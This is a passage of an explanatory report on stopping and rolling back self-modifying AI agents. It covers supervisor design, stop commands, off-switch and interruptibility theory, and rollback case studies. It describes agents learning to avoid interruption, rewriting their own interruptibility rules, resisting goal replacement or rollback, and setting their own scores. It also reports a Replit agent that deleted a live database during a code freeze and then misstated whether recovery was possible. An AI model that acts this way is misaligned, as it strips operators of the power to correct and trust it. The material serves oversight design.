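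The advisory describes a weakness and reports no attack. Its severity rating is high even though only the owner's agent could use the tool, because OpenClaw's security model does not treat the language model as trusted. That is a sensible assumption for any system that edits itself. A denylist is also weakest in such a system, because an agent that builds a tool overnight, with its own new settings, will not add those settings to the list of things it must not touch.

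An allowlist also has drawbacks. A person has to approve every new setting, even the harmless ones, and a permitted setting can matter more than it seems. OpenClaw's list, for example, includes some model settings. Razzhigaev and colleagues warn that an agent able to pick its own model can become more capable, change what it refuses to do, become easier to manipulate through hostile text, and raise its costs by orders of magnitude, all while its users see the same interface. Their own system, Ouroboros, treats a change of model as a configuration change that leaves an audit record.

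A list also restricts only the tool it is attached to. An OpenClaw agent whose tools are not sandboxed might be able to edit a settings file without using that tool. File permissions that apply to every tool would prevent this.

### A supervisor the agent cannot edit

Ouroboros puts these ideas into practice in an agent that rewrites its own core code. Hope, its longest publicly documented deployment, had run for 161 days by 6 August 2026 and dealt with about 3,600 people through seven channels, including web chat, voice and email. In that time, 1,085 commits (saved changes) modified its program, nearly seven a day, and the agent wrote 94.2% of them.

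The controls on it fall into layers, and the agent has more influence over some than others:

| Control | Where it is | What the agent can do to it |
|---|---|---|
| Launcher and supervisor, which start and stop the agent | Outside the code the agent edits | Nothing by ordinary means |
| Spending cap | Outside the agent | Cannot raise it with its ordinary tools |
| Governance files, including a "constitution" of principles | With the agent's files, behind a guard | Blocked from ordinary edits; in the most permissive mode, can propose some changes for review |
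| Review of changes | Partly in the code the agent edits | Can propose changes, which then go through review |

The operator chooses one of three modes. Light, the strictest, blocks all edits to the agent's own code. Advanced allows ordinary edits but protects the governance files. Pro also allows edits to protected files if they pass review, so the protection of those files depends on the reviewers' judgement, though under the constitution the agent still cannot delete its core principles.

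When the agent wants to change its code, the proposal goes through four steps:

1. **Fixed checks.** A program checks the version, the size of the change and the boundaries around data.
2. **Fingerprint.** The program computes a short code from the exact text of the change. If anybody alters the text, the code no longer matches.
3. **Review.** Several language models examine the change. If too few of them return a verdict, the result cannot count as a clean pass.
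4. **Second fingerprint.** The program computes the code again and abandons the change if it differs from the first.

The fingerprints prevent an agent from showing reviewers a harmless edit and then committing a different one, whether through deceit or because two of its tasks were writing to the same file. They don't ensure that the reviewers' verdict is right, and Razzhigaev and colleagues acknowledge that the reviewing models can share blind spots with the agent. An additional reviewer checks how the change fits the whole program, but only in the more expensive of the two context settings.

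Hope's reviewers blocked 63.5% of its recent attempts to edit itself. That rate could reflect strict reviewers or an agent that proposes many bad edits. The deployment recorded 1,522 reviewed attempts in total. If each of the 1,085 commits came from one of those attempts, reviewers blocked only about 29% over the whole period, which would mean the rate has risen steeply. But the counts may not correspond one to one, because a blocked edit can come back in revised form. Neither percentage measures how many harmful edits got through, which is what an operator would most like to know.

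The stop command does not depend on a model's judgment. An authenticated operator types "/panic" in a private channel. The supervisor reads each message before the agent does, recognises the command and terminates the agent along with every process it started. If the agent read its messages first, a crash, a long queue or a bad edit to its message-handling code could keep the command from working. Members of the public use other channels, where their messages cannot directly invoke the tools for committing code, restarting or running system commands. The supervisor cannot stop or undo work that has already left the machine, such as a sent email.

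The spending cap limits damage even if nobody is watching. Hope had spent $110,600 on models by August, and its background loop can start new tasks without a human prompt. An agent stuck in a self-improvement loop would eventually reach the cap and could not raise it with its ordinary tools.

Razzhigaev and colleagues report that no recorded episode resisted an operator's shutdown, but they do not count the shutdowns, so the record may rest on many tests or very few. In one event, something deleted nearly all of the agent's unsaved working files, and a rescue routine in the agent's own code ran before an operator reset the system. The routine already existed, worked as intended and did not oppose the reset. But a few edits could turn a routine that saves work before a reset into one that delays the reset until it has finished saving. The researchers conclude that such routines may evolve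 with the agent, while the power to halt, replace or roll back the system has to stay with the supervisor.

This evidence comes from a single lineage of one system. The people who built it describe it in the paper, and the agent itself contributed records and reflections. The evidence supports the claim that an operator can keep a working stop control over an agent that edits itself every day for five months. It can't establish how the design would hold up against an agent trying to get around it. Boundaries can leak easily. Some of the researchers' earlier benchmark runs inherited the operator's home directory, so the agent could put files on the operator's real desktop. Later versions moved the files elsewhere, but the researchers concede that full isolation would need a stronger sandbox.

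### Reasons to leave the switch alone

The switch is easier to keep separate from the system if the system has no reason to tamper with it. In staged tests, some language models have interfered with attempts to shut them down. Long before those tests, researchers had asked when a system that pursues a goal would prefer to keep its off switch working.

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell et al., 2016) models the question as a game between a robot and a human. The robot's goal is to do what is good for the human, but it is uncertain what that is. It is considering an action whose value to the human is *U*. It can act at once, bypassing the switch; announce the action and wait for the human to allow it or switch the robot off; or switch itself off, which has a value of 0.

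| Robot's choice | Value if the human would allow the action | Value if the human would press the switch |
|---|---|---|
| Act at once | *U* | *U* |
| Announce and wait | *U* | 0 |
| Switch itself off | 0 | 0 |

Suppose the shop's agent wants to pay a batch of refunds. It estimates a probability of 0.8 that the batch is worth +10 to the shop, through customers who come back, and 0.2 that it is worth −20, because the claims are false. The expected value of acting at once is

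0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × (−20) = 4.

If the agent waits, and a manager who always knows which kind of batch it is vetoes the bad ones, the expected value is

0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 0 = 8.

Waiting is worth 4 more, even though the agent was fairly confident that the refunds were good. All of the gain comes from the bad batches that the manager stops. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove more generally that if the human always chooses correctly, waiting is never worse than the alternatives, and is strictly better whenever the agent thinks the action could turn out either good or bad.

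Real managers make mistakes. Let the manager err at rate *e*, vetoing a good batch or allowing a bad one with that probability. Waiting is now worth

0.8 × 10 × (1 − *e*) + 0.2 × (−20) × *e* = 8 − 12*e*.

This exceeds 4 only if *e* is below one third. Above that rate, an agent that cares only about the shop's interests does better by bypassing the manager. The researchers give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, which should not offer the child an off switch.

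A single error rate is a simplification. In the paper's model, people get important decisions right more often than trivial ones. The probability that the human allows an action is 1 / (1 + exp(−*U*/β)), where β measures how unreliable the human is. A bad batch of refunds would do twice as much harm as a good batch does good, so at β = 10 the manager wrongly vetoes 27% of good batches but allows only 12% of bad ones. Waiting is then worth about 5.4, which is still better than acting at once. At β = 20 the two error rates are 38% and 27%, waiting is worth about 3.9, and the agent does slightly better by acting at once.

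### How confidence wears the incentive away

The threshold of one third also depends on how sure the agent is. If it comes to believe that good batches are more common, the manager has fewer bad ones to catch and her mistakes cost more in comparison:

| Agent's probability that the refunds are good | Value of acting at once | Value of waiting for a perfect manager | Waiting pays only if the manager errs less than |
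|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 4.0 | 8.0 | 33% |
| 0.95 | 8.5 | 9.5 | 9.5% |
| 0.99 | 9.7 | 9.9 | 2.0% |

At 99% confidence, the manager has to be right at least 98% of the time, and few people reviewing refunds all day would be that accurate. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues show that a robot that is completely certain of its action's value has reason to wait for a human only if that human never errs. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) restates their result in a different formal setting. The robot has less incentive to wait if it is too certain of what the human wants and knows the human is irrational.

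This matters for agents that learn from their own records, because the confidence shown in the table may be unjustified. In a simulation by Shao and colleagues, one highly rated refund was enough to mislead a service agent. If an agent reasoned like the robot and its memory was full of records of grateful customers, it would grow more confident about refunds and see less value in the manager just when the shop needed her most.

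Designers can't solve this by making the agent as uncertain as possible, because an agent with no idea what the shop wants can't pick out good actions to propose. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that the human gains most from the game when the robot's uncertainty matches the evidence it has. They also found that extra uncertainty does more harm when the robot has more actions to choose from, and a shop agent has a great many.

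The game also assumes that the robot can learn about *U* only from the human's decision. A robot with another source of information might do best to disable the switch, consult that source and then decide for itself. The game further assumes that the robot's goal is the human's good from the start, which an operator cannot take for granted in a language model with a prompt and a memory. *The Oversight Game* (2025) drops the requirement that the agent be uncertain about what the human wants. The agent repeatedly chooses between acting alone and asking, and it learns to ask because of how the designer sets the rewards. An operator then depends on having set the rewards well.

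### Learners that ignore interruptions

A system can also learn to avoid its switch without reasoning about it. Orseau and Armstrong, in *Safely Interruptible Agents*, describe a warehouse robot that earns 0.6 for sorting boxes indoors and 1 for carrying boxes in from outside. It rains half the time, and then a person has to shut the robot down and carry it in, so it earns nothing. Going outside therefore earns 0.5 on average, and the robot learns to stay indoors. Nobody intended to teach it that, and a robot that was shut down with a red button could learn to avoid the button in the same way.

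The paper gives a smaller example with exact values. The agent gives each step's reward half the weight of the previous step's. It can stay where it is and collect 0.9 at every step, worth 1.8 in total, or move to a place that gives 1 at every step, worth 2. An operator sometimes interrupts it in the new place, and it earns 0 for that step. If the interruptions occur at least half the time, moving is worth less than 1.75, so an agent that takes them into account stays where it is, and the operator never gets to interrupt it again.

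Orseau and Armstrong propose treating an interruption as a temporary change to the agent's behaviour rather than as an event in its environment. They call a learner safely interruptible if, in the long run, it acts as though it will never be interrupted again. This property depends on a detail of how the learner updates its estimates of each action's value. In Q-learning, a standard method, the update is calculated as if the agent will take the best available action next, so forcing it to take a worse one doesn't bias the estimates in the long run. Sarsa, a closely related method, uses the action the agent actually takes next, so forced actions affect the estimates and the agent learns to avoid the places where they happen. Sarsa becomes safely interruptible if its update instead uses an action drawn from the agent's uninterrupted behaviour.

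These proofs hold under conditions that a deployed system may not meet. The agent has to keep trying every action in every situation, and frequent interruptions could prevent that. In the proofs, the mechanism may therefore ignore some presses of the button, though the chance that it obeys rises towards certainty over time. An operator could hardly accept that in an emergency stop. Orseau and Armstrong also leave open whether all learning methods can have the property. One example they name is policy search, the family that includes the usual reinforcement training of language models.

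### When the system can edit the property away

Orseau and Armstrong's design has a more basic problem for software that changes itself, because the rule that turns a button press into an interruption and the learning rule that ignores interruptions are both part of the agent. If the agent can rewrite its own code, it can rewrite both rules.

In the numerical example, the agent that ignores interruptions keeps moving to the place with the higher reward and collects less than 1.75, while the agent that avoids interruptions collects 1.8. An agent that expected more interruptions and could choose its own learning rule would therefore collect more reward by switching to the one that avoids the operator.

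How likely an agent is to make such an edit depends on how it evaluates its future. Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016), in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, compare three idealised agents that can make any change to themselves at any time:

- **An agent that overlooks the effects of its own edits.** It predicts its future as though it would go on behaving as it does now, so it is indifferent between editing itself and not. It may remove a safety property by accident.
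- **An agent that scores the future by whatever goal it will have then.** Its best move is to give itself a goal that awards full marks for everything.
- **An agent that foresees the effects of its edits and judges them by its present goal.** It makes only harmless changes to itself, because a future version with a different goal would do worse by the present one.

The paper illustrates the second kind with a chess program. Its task is to win games, but it finds a bug in the text interface that lets it set its own score to the maximum. After that, it no longer needs to play chess, only to stop anyone from changing the scoring back, so it would resist rollback in particular.

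Everitt and colleagues prove that the third kind of agent performs well by its original goal. But if the designers got that goal wrong and want to replace it, the agent has reason to resist, because it expects to do worse by its current goal after the replacement. An operator who restores Monday's prompt is making this kind of replacement. The theorems apply to agents with perfect foresight and unlimited power to edit themselves. No current product resembles these agents, so the theorems identify pressures to watch for but do not predict what the shop's agent will do.

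*Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) gives a method for rewriting a goal so that the agent accepts updates sent through designated channels and has no incentive to modify itself. However, a goal that guarantees the agent will accept updates does not in general guarantee that it will stop on command. Removing the incentive to self-modify also does not prevent accidents. The agent at PocketOS had nothing to gain from deleting the backups, and an agent with a flawless goal could still overwrite its supervisor's files while tidying a folder, if it had permission to write there.

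## Returning to an earlier version

After stopping the shop's agent, the operator still needs something to answer customers. Operators usually roll back to the last-known-good version, the most recent saved version that somebody saw working. That version can be hard to identify if the agent got worse gradually, but suppose a single edit caused the problem. The agent behaved well on Monday evening, an edit that night told it to grant every refund, and the staff noticed on Wednesday morning.

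### Rollback and its alternatives

The operator could respond in other ways. Switching off the refund flag stops the payments within seconds, but the instruction stays in the prompt and the agent keeps promising money. Restoring a backup of the order records repairs data that the agent damaged but does not change the agent. Rolling forward means adding another change, such as a sentence that caps refunds at $50, but that change is written in a hurry and nobody has seen the resulting version work.

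Backup and rollback overlap more for an agent than for an ordinary program. Notes in an agent's memory can act as instructions, so restoring the memory from a backup also rolls back part of the agent.

Repairing forwards is sometimes the better choice. If Monday night's edit also closed a loophole that fraudsters were using, restoring Monday's prompt would reopen it. An operator can also combine rollback with a forward repair. AWS, Amazon's cloud-computing business, suggests that after a rollback operators consider rolling back other environments that might have the same fault, or wait for a corrected release if the fault seems specific to one environment. It also says they should be able to compare the current release with the one they plan to restore, down to the versions of the software libraries. A person can compare two prompts in minutes but would learn nothing from a line-by-line comparison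 of two sets of model weights.

### How often rollback ends an incident

*How to Fight Production Incidents?* (Ghosh and colleagues, 2022) examined severe incidents at Microsoft Teams, a workplace chat and meeting service. According to Satarin's 2023 slides of the same title, which summarise the paper, the sample had 152 incidents and rollback was the remedy in 22.4% of them, or about 34. No other remedy was more common. *An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services* (Chen, Yan and colleagues, 2025) sorted severe incidents in Microsoft's AI services from 2020 to 2024 into similar categories, but Microsoft did not let the researchers publish the number of incidents.

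| What ended the incident | Teams | Generative AI services |
|---|---|---|
| Rollback | 22.4% | 15.2% |
| Change to infrastructure, such as more servers | 21.1% | 12.1% |
| Fix by a customer or another company | 15.8% | 10.0% |
| Corrected configuration | 13.2% | 13.0% |
| Improvised fix | 11.8% | 22.4% |
| Corrected code | 7.9% | 7.6% |
| Recovery without intervention | 7.9% | 19.7% |

These figures are not success rates, because they leave out rollbacks that failed and the totals include failures such as worn-out hardware, where there was no change to reverse. Rollback does much better where it applies. It ended 47% of the roughly 19 Teams incidents that began with a configuration bug, while a corrected configuration ended 21%. It was also significantly faster than fixing code or configuration by hand. But in about 30% of all the Teams incidents, poor documentation, poor procedures or manual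 deployment steps delayed recovery even after engineers had found the cause, so being ready takes more than having an old version to restore.

*Failures and Fixes* (2020), a much smaller study, found the opposite preference. Rollback helped resolve five incidents, and a newly deployed fix helped resolve seven. These counts are too small to show which is better.

Nearly all of this evidence comes from changes that people wrote. A self-modifying agent changes more often, so a larger share of its faults probably follow a recent change that someone could reverse. Reversing the change requires a version saved before it was made.

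### Keeping versions to return to

Rollback relies on immutable versions, which are saved copies that nobody edits afterwards. Any change, even one corrected letter, produces a new version with its own identifier.

For code, the quickest arrangement keeps two installed copies and a pointer that determines which one customers reach. Engineers call this blue/green deployment, and AWS (2021) describes it as shifting traffic between two identical environments that run different versions. It works like this:

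1. The blue copy serves customers.
2. The operator installs the new version as the green copy and tests it.
3. The operator changes the pointer, so new requests go to green.
4. Blue stays installed. If green misbehaves, the operator changes the pointer back.

The alternative to blue/green deployment is a rolling update, which replaces the old version on a few servers at a time. AWS's *Build safe and resilient deployment pipelines for Amazon ECS* notes that a rolling update needs less capacity, but going back means setting up the old version again. Blue/green costs more while two full environments run. AWS's *Deployment guardrails for updating models in production* describes a similar approach for models, in which traffic moves from one model to another gradually or after a trial on a small share of it. In either case, the two copies often share one database or memory, and switching traffic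 back does not undo changes to the shared data.

Prompts and skills are mostly text, so version control suits them. Restoring all the files to an earlier version is simple. Undoing one edit while keeping later ones is less reliable, because a later edit may have changed the same lines or may depend on the earlier one. The operator also has to end open sessions, since an agent that reads its prompt at the start of a session will keep following the bad version until the session closes.

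A memory snapshot is a copy of the whole memory at one moment. If the agent is writing at that moment, the copy may contain half an edit, so the operator should pause writing first. Restoring the snapshot into a new store and directing the agent there is better than overwriting the faulty memory, which someone will want to examine. The interval between snapshots limits how much good work a rollback discards. With one snapshot each evening, a rollback after a fault at four in the afternoon discards most of a day's notes for the shop.

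Restoring a model checkpoint, a saved set of weights, also requires software that matches it. Chen and colleagues mention an incident in which code for fine-tuning (further training of a model on new data) was incompatible with the code that ran the model. Engineers ended the incident by restoring the earlier version of the running code in the affected regions. If a vendor hosts the model, only the vendor can restore old weights, and the shop can request a named version only while the vendor offers it.

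To restore Monday's agent, the operator needs both saved copies of each layer and a record of which versions of the prompt, memory, tools, code and model were in service together that day.

### When only some layers go back

Suppose that when the agent loosened refunds in Monday night's edit, it also invented an abbreviation, GW, and defined it in the prompt as a goodwill refund promised but not yet paid. On Tuesday it used GW in notes it saved to memory. On Wednesday the operator restores Monday's prompt but leaves the memory alone, hoping to keep two days of useful notes.

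| Time | Event | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Wednesday, 9:00 | The operator restores Monday's prompt | The prompt limits refunds again; the memory still holds the GW notes and the note that refunds earn five stars |
| Wednesday, 10:15 | A customer asks about an $80 refund promised on Tuesday | The agent finds "GW 80" with no explanation, takes it for gift wrap and apologises for the wrapping |
| Wednesday, 14:00 | A customer wants money back for worn shoes | The prompt favours refusing and the remembered ratings favour paying, so the answer could go either way |
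| Thursday, 2:00 | The nightly edit reads the memory and the ratings | The agent writes the generous instruction back into the prompt |
| Thursday, 9:00 | Staff see unjustified refunds again | The operator may conclude that Monday's prompt was faulty too |

If the operator instead restores Monday's memory and keeps Wednesday's prompt, the agent looks for GW notes, finds none and wrongly tells customers that nobody promised them anything.

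Restoring both layers gives the shop a coherent agent again, but one with no record of Tuesday's promises. Staff have to find those in the memory they set aside, and the rollback doesn't reverse refunds already paid. The operator also has to block the nightly edit for a while. Monday's agent made a bad edit based on ratings that favored refunds. If the ratings still favor refunds, the restored agent may make the same edit on Wednesday night.

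### Knight Capital: old code and a new flag

A partial rollback can do damage quickly, as it did on 1 August 2012 at Knight Capital, a stock-trading firm that accounted for about 10% of trading in US-listed shares that year. The SEC, the US markets regulator, describes the incident in *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013).

Knight had a program that took each customer's order and sent smaller orders to the exchanges until it had filled the original. The program still contained a function called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003. Power Peg relied on a counter to detect when an order was complete. In 2005 Knight moved the counter to another part of the program and did not test Power Peg again. This did no harm for seven years because nothing activated Power Peg.

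In July 2012 Knight installed new code for a New York Stock Exchange programme that was about to start. The code replaced an older function, Power Peg, and reused its flag, so an order carrying the flag would now activate the new function. A technician failed to install the code on one of the eight servers. No second person checked the installation, and Knight had no written procedure requiring such a check.

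When orders with the flag arrived on 1 August, seven servers handled them correctly. On the eighth, the flag activated Power Peg, which kept sending orders because it received no signal to stop. While trying to fix this, Knight's staff removed the new code from the seven servers that were working correctly. The old code this restored included Power Peg, and incoming orders still carried the flag, so those servers also began sending orders without stopping.

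In about 45 minutes, 212 customer orders turned into 4 million trades. Knight lost more than $460 million, or about $10 million a minute. The SEC's order supports the finding that the rollback made things worse, but it does not separate the losses before the rollback from those after it, so we cannot use it to estimate how much worse.

Knight's staff restored the old code, but incoming orders still carried the flag. That code had run without trouble until the week before, but only because no orders carried the flag then. A last-known-good version is known to be good only with the inputs it received at the time. If Knight had also removed the flag from incoming orders, the old code would probably have been harmless.

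Knight might also have found the right cause sooner. From about 8:01 that morning, an internal system sent staff 97 emails that mentioned the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed these emails as alerts, and staff did not act on them before or after the market opened at 9:30. The SEC also criticised the lack of guidance on when to disconnect a faulty system from the market. Disconnecting the system first would have given staff time to discover their mistake while it was not trading.

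At Knight, people reused the flag in a planned release. A self-modifying agent can create the same problem overnight by reusing a tag. If Monday's version treats the tag "priority" as permission to refund without asking, and Tuesday's version adds that tag to every complaint about a late parcel, restoring Monday's version would trigger a refund for each of those complaints.

### Releasing a new format in two steps

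Engineers can prevent many such mismatches by planning the rollback before they release a change. In *Ensuring rollback safety during deployments*, Sandeep Pokkunuri, an engineer at AWS, writes that the most common obstacle to rollback is a change in how programs store data or communicate. For example, if a new version starts compressing the files it saves, the old version can't read them.

Pokkunuri's main example is a service that stores data as XML and wants to switch to JSON, another text format for structured data. It runs on many servers, and an update reaches them gradually. If one release made the whole switch, the first servers to get it would write JSON that the rest could not read. Amazon therefore divides the change in two:

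| Version | Reads | Writes | Safe to go back one version? |
|---|---|---|---|
| V1, the original | XML | XML | |
| V2, "prepare" | XML and JSON | XML | Yes, because no JSON exists yet |
| V3, "activate" | XML and JSON | JSON | Yes, because V2 can read both |

Each step can be reversed on its own, but once V3 has written any JSON, Amazon cannot safely return to V1, because V1 cannot read JSON. Amazon usually waits a few days between the steps to make sure it will not need V1 again. It also checks that every server has received V2, which Knight did not do, because any server that was missed would start failing as soon as V3 began to write JSON. Later versions must still be able to read XML until the company has converted every old file.

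Some incompatible changes look trivial. Suppose two servers send each other a signal every five seconds and close the connection if a signal doesn't arrive on time. An engineer changes the interval to ten seconds. During the release, servers running the old version don't receive signals from updated servers in time, so they disconnect. A rollback causes the same problem while the two versions coexist. Engineers can make the change safely by first making every server tolerate a ten-second interval, and only then sending signals less often.

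People easily overlook rollback problems in code, so Amazon tests for them. The test installs the new version on half the servers and then on all of them, then restores the old version in the same stages, with simulated customer traffic throughout. Pokkunuri recalls a fault that went undetected in a test environment because each service had only one server, so the old and new versions never ran side by side.

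### When the agent invents the format

An agent that changes its own notation overnight skips the "prepare" step. Every saved version predates the new notation, so none can read it. GW was a format of this kind.

Ordinary software usually fails visibly on data it can't read. A language model tends to find some meaning in almost anything, so an older version that misreads a newer version's notes may produce a confident but wrong reply instead of an error message. It may also delete notes that make no sense to it when it tidies the memory. Amazon guards against a similar loss by having its programs, where feasible, preserve any fields they don't recognise when they save a record.

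Pokkunuri generally advises against custom formats and recommends storing a format version number with the data. The shop could apply both rules with a small program, outside the agent's reach, that accepts only notes in an agreed form and stamps each one with a version number. This would reduce the problem but not remove it, because the agent could still put a private abbreviation in a free-text field. The shop could also require the agent to wait several days between adding the definition of GW to its prompt and writing GW notes, so that the recent saved prompts would all contain the definition by then.

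Amazon's rehearsal also works for agents. Before accepting an edit, the operator runs the edited agent on sample conversations and lets it write to a copy of the memory. The operator then starts the previous version on that copy and asks it about the promises recorded there.

### An old version that no longer fits

Even a well-preserved version can become useless if the systems around it change. In 2024 the speaker company Sonos replaced its mobile app with a redesigned one that lacked several important functions. Customers asked for the old app, called S2, and chief executive Patrick Spence considered bringing it back. On 22 August, Android Authority (2024) reported that he had decided against it.

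Sonos still had the old app, S2, but its product also included software on the speakers and in the cloud, and the company had been updating both for months to suit the new app. In a statement quoted by AlexPermit (2024) on Sonos's user forum, Spence said that extensive testing had found S2 to be less reliable than customers remembered, and that releasing it again would make the problems worse. TechRadar's *Sorry, Sonos fans* adds that the old app already had plenty of faults. Sonos had an interest in defending its new app, and the reports of Spence's statement give no test results, but the explanation is plausible. It would also have been much harder to roll back the speakers in customers' homes than an app.

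The new app's problems cost Sonos between $20 million and $30 million in lost sales, and Spence left in January 2025, according to Fortune (2025). The company could probably have returned to S2 in the first weeks, before the speaker and cloud software had changed much. To remain able to go back, it would have had to test each speaker and cloud update against both the old app and the new one.

An agent that edits itself every night can lose the option of returning to an earlier version faster. A month-old prompt may refer to tools the agent has since replaced and rely on a memory structure it has since changed. If the operator saves all the layers together, the old versions will at least be compatible with each other. But they still have to work with the payment company's current interface, which the shop can't roll back.

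### Changing a program while it runs

The simplest way to restore Monday's agent is to stop the current one, load Monday's saved state and start again. Operators of a busy service may want to avoid this interruption by switching versions while the program runs. In *A formal framework for on-line software version change*, Gupta, Jalote and Barua (1996) proved that such a switch cannot always be verified in advance.

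*An Event-based Formal Framework for Dynamic Software Update* (An, Ma and colleagues, 2015) restates a definition of a valid change to a running program. A change is valid if, within a finite time, the program arrives at a reachable state of the new version. A program's state consists of the values it holds and the point it has reached in its instructions. A state is reachable for a version if that version could have got into it by itself, from a normal start. In a rollback, the "new version" in this definition is the older one.

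Gupta and colleagues showed that validity is undecidable in general, meaning that no procedure can correctly determine, for every program, change and moment, whether the change is valid. Intuitively, the answer depends on what the program will do after the change, and no general method can predict even whether an arbitrary program will ever finish.

Verification is still possible in some cases. The same paper gives conditions that guarantee validity for programs in one common style of language. A checker based on them can approve some changes with certainty, but it will reject or leave undecided others that would have been fine. Restoring every layer from one snapshot while the agent is stopped mostly avoids the question, which is another reason to restore the layers together, since Monday's version was actually in that state on Monday.

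A valid update can still be a bad one. *Specifying and Verifying the Correctness of Dynamic Software Updates* (Hayden, Magill and colleagues, 2012) gives the example of a file server whose new version limits the connections from any one computer. If a computer already has more than the limit and keeps them open, the updated server never reaches a state that the new version could have reached alone. The update is therefore invalid, even though users would want to keep those connections, while an update that disconnected everyone would be valid.

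Hayden and colleagues suggest instead specifying what a user should experience. For a data store, the specification might be that anything a user saved before the update is still there afterwards. They took several programs written in C, including the widely used data store Redis, and combined the old and new versions of each into a single program that existing tools could check. The tools found faulty updates, and checking a combined program took about four times as long as checking one version. No such tool can check a prompt, but the shop could use the same idea to test whether a customer who received a promise on Tuesday can find out about it after the rollback.

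The timing of a rollback also matters. An and colleagues describe a program that issues a token, a kind of digital ticket, and later verifies it. If someone replaces the program between those two steps with a version that uses different encryption, the new version can't verify the old token and the system stalls. They propose a monitor that tracks recent actions and allows a replacement only when no such pair of steps is in progress. The monitor never allows an unsafe replacement, but it may block some safe ones and can't guarantee that a safe moment will come. With 300 conversations open, the shop's agent is nearly always partway through a refund, so the operator would do better to hand the conversations to staff, stop the agent and then restore the earlier version.

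### Finding out whether rollback will work

In July 2025 the software entrepreneur Jason Lemkin was building an application with Replit's coding agent when it deleted his live database during a code freeze. According to his posts, which LatestLY reproduces, when he asked about recovery, Replit told him that its rollback did not cover databases and that it had destroyed every version of this one. He then found that "the rollback did work". Fortune (2025) says instead that the agent told him rollback would fail and that he recovered the data manually. In both accounts, the agent was wrong about recovery.

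According to a description quoted in The Stack, Replit's rollback function covers edits by the user or the AI, database changes and the AI's conversation context. The product therefore restored the layers together, which the shop's operator failed to do in the GW example. Because the conversation is rolled back too, a restored agent may have no record of the deletion, so anyone who wants to investigate should copy the conversation before rolling back.

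These reports don't establish why the agent gave the wrong answer. Lemkin suspected that it had either made the answer up or not known about the options. The reason matters little to an operator. A language model can describe a recovery function fluently without having checked whether it exists, and someone who believed this agent could have abandoned recoverable data or, worse, begun rebuilding on top of it. The operator needs to inspect the saved versions directly, through a control plane that doesn't depend on the agent's account.

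Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion unacceptable. Fortune reports that the company began automatically separating development and live databases, improved rollback, and added a mode in which the agent can plan but not touch live code. An operator can take a further precaution without the vendor's help by restoring last week's version to a separate environment once a month, timing the restore, and having someone talk to the restored version.

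## What a rollback cannot undo

A rollback restores what the operator saved, but an agent also changes things that no saved version contains. Suppose the shop has restored Monday's prompt and memory together. On Tuesday the agent paid 60 refunds, and customers now have the money. It also wrote a summary of its generous refund policy, and a second agent copied the summary and used it to build a tool. The first agent spent $3,000 of its $5,000 monthly payout limit, but the restored records show the full $5,000 as available.

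The refunds are external effects, things the system has done in the outside world. The summary and the tool are derived state, because the agents produced them from an earlier item that still influences them. The $3,000 is authority that the agent has already used. The operator can offset some external effects, but has to search for derived state and keep the record of used authority where the rollback won't change it.

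### Which actions can be reversed

*Revisable by Design* (Zhai, Li and Wang, 2026) classifies an agent's actions by what it would take to undo them. The classification covers only changes to the outside world, because an operator can always cut the agent's context back to an earlier point.

| Class | Meaning | Examples from the paper | Example at the shop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Idempotent | Changes nothing outside the agent | Reading a file, querying a database | Looking up an order |
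| Reversible | An exact opposite exists | Creating a file, setting a flag | Marking an order "return expected" |
| Compensable | No exact opposite exists, but a further action makes the result acceptable | Sending an email, booking a ticket that carries a cancellation fee | Booking a courier to collect a parcel |
| Irreversible | No compensation exists, or it costs too much | Settling a financial transaction, deleting unique data without a backup | Telling one customer another's address |

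Engineers usually call an action idempotent if repeating it has no further effect. The paper's class is narrower because it includes only actions that have no outside effect even the first time.

Zhai and colleagues prove that if an agent has already taken a compensable action that conflicts with what its user now wants, no method can avoid having to compensate for it. If the action was irreversible, no method can fully satisfy the user. The proof follows almost directly from the definitions, but it implies that better tools can reduce these losses and a more capable model cannot. For example, a payment service could add a cancel command, or a developer could move the irreversible steps to the end of a task.

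An action's class can also change over time. The shop may be able to cancel a refund that the payment company has not yet processed. A day later, it would have to ask the customer to send the money back.

The paper proposes a "reversibility ratio", the share of an agent's tools that are idempotent or reversible, as a measure of how hard its work will be to revise. It uses the ratio to derive a minimum number of hard-to-reverse actions in a task of a given length, but that result holds only if the agent uses its tools about equally often. If nine of the shop agent's ten tools look things up and the tenth pays refunds, the ratio is 0.9, yet refunds could be half of the agent's actions. Counting actions in the log would be more informative. The ratio also assumes a fixed set of tools, and an agent that builds tools overnight will have some that nobody has classified.

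The classes do help in deciding how far back to go. Zhai and colleagues tested a rule that keeps everything before the earliest conflicting action, undoes what it can from that point on, and replans the rest. In three simulated office tasks, such as planning an event, a user changed the request after the agent had acted on it. A language model scored the outcomes from 1 to 5. The rule averaged 3.07 and threw away 0.78 completed steps per run. Undoing everything and starting again averaged 3.17 and threw away 11.41 steps, but the difference in scores was not statistically significant. Carrying on without undoing anything averaged 2.78. Because the tools were simulated, the experiment does not measure how often a real airline or bank would refuse to cancel.

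### Undoing a chain of actions

Database researchers faced a similar problem in the 1980s. A database transaction either takes effect completely or not at all. This is ideal for a transfer that lasts a fraction of a second, but a transaction that lasts hours can hold up everyone else who needs the same data. In *Sagas* (1987), Hector Garcia-Molina and Kenneth Salem proposed splitting a long transaction into short ones, T₁, T₂, T₃ and so on, each with a compensating operation, C₁, C₂, C₃ and so on. If T₄ fails, the system runs C₃, then C₂, then C₁.

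Suppose a customer asks the shop's agent for a $60 lamp, and the courier turns out not to deliver to that address:

| Step | What the agent does | What remains afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| T₁ | Places the order with the warehouse | An open order |
| T₂ | Charges the customer's card $60 | A payment |
| T₃ | Emails "Your lamp arrives on Thursday" | A message in the customer's inbox |
| T₄ | Books the courier, who refuses | Nothing, so the undoing starts here |
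| C₃ | Emails a correction | Two messages in the inbox |
| C₂ | Refunds the $60 | A charge and a refund on the customer's statement, and perhaps a card fee for the shop |
| C₁ | Cancels the order | A cancelled order in the warehouse's records |

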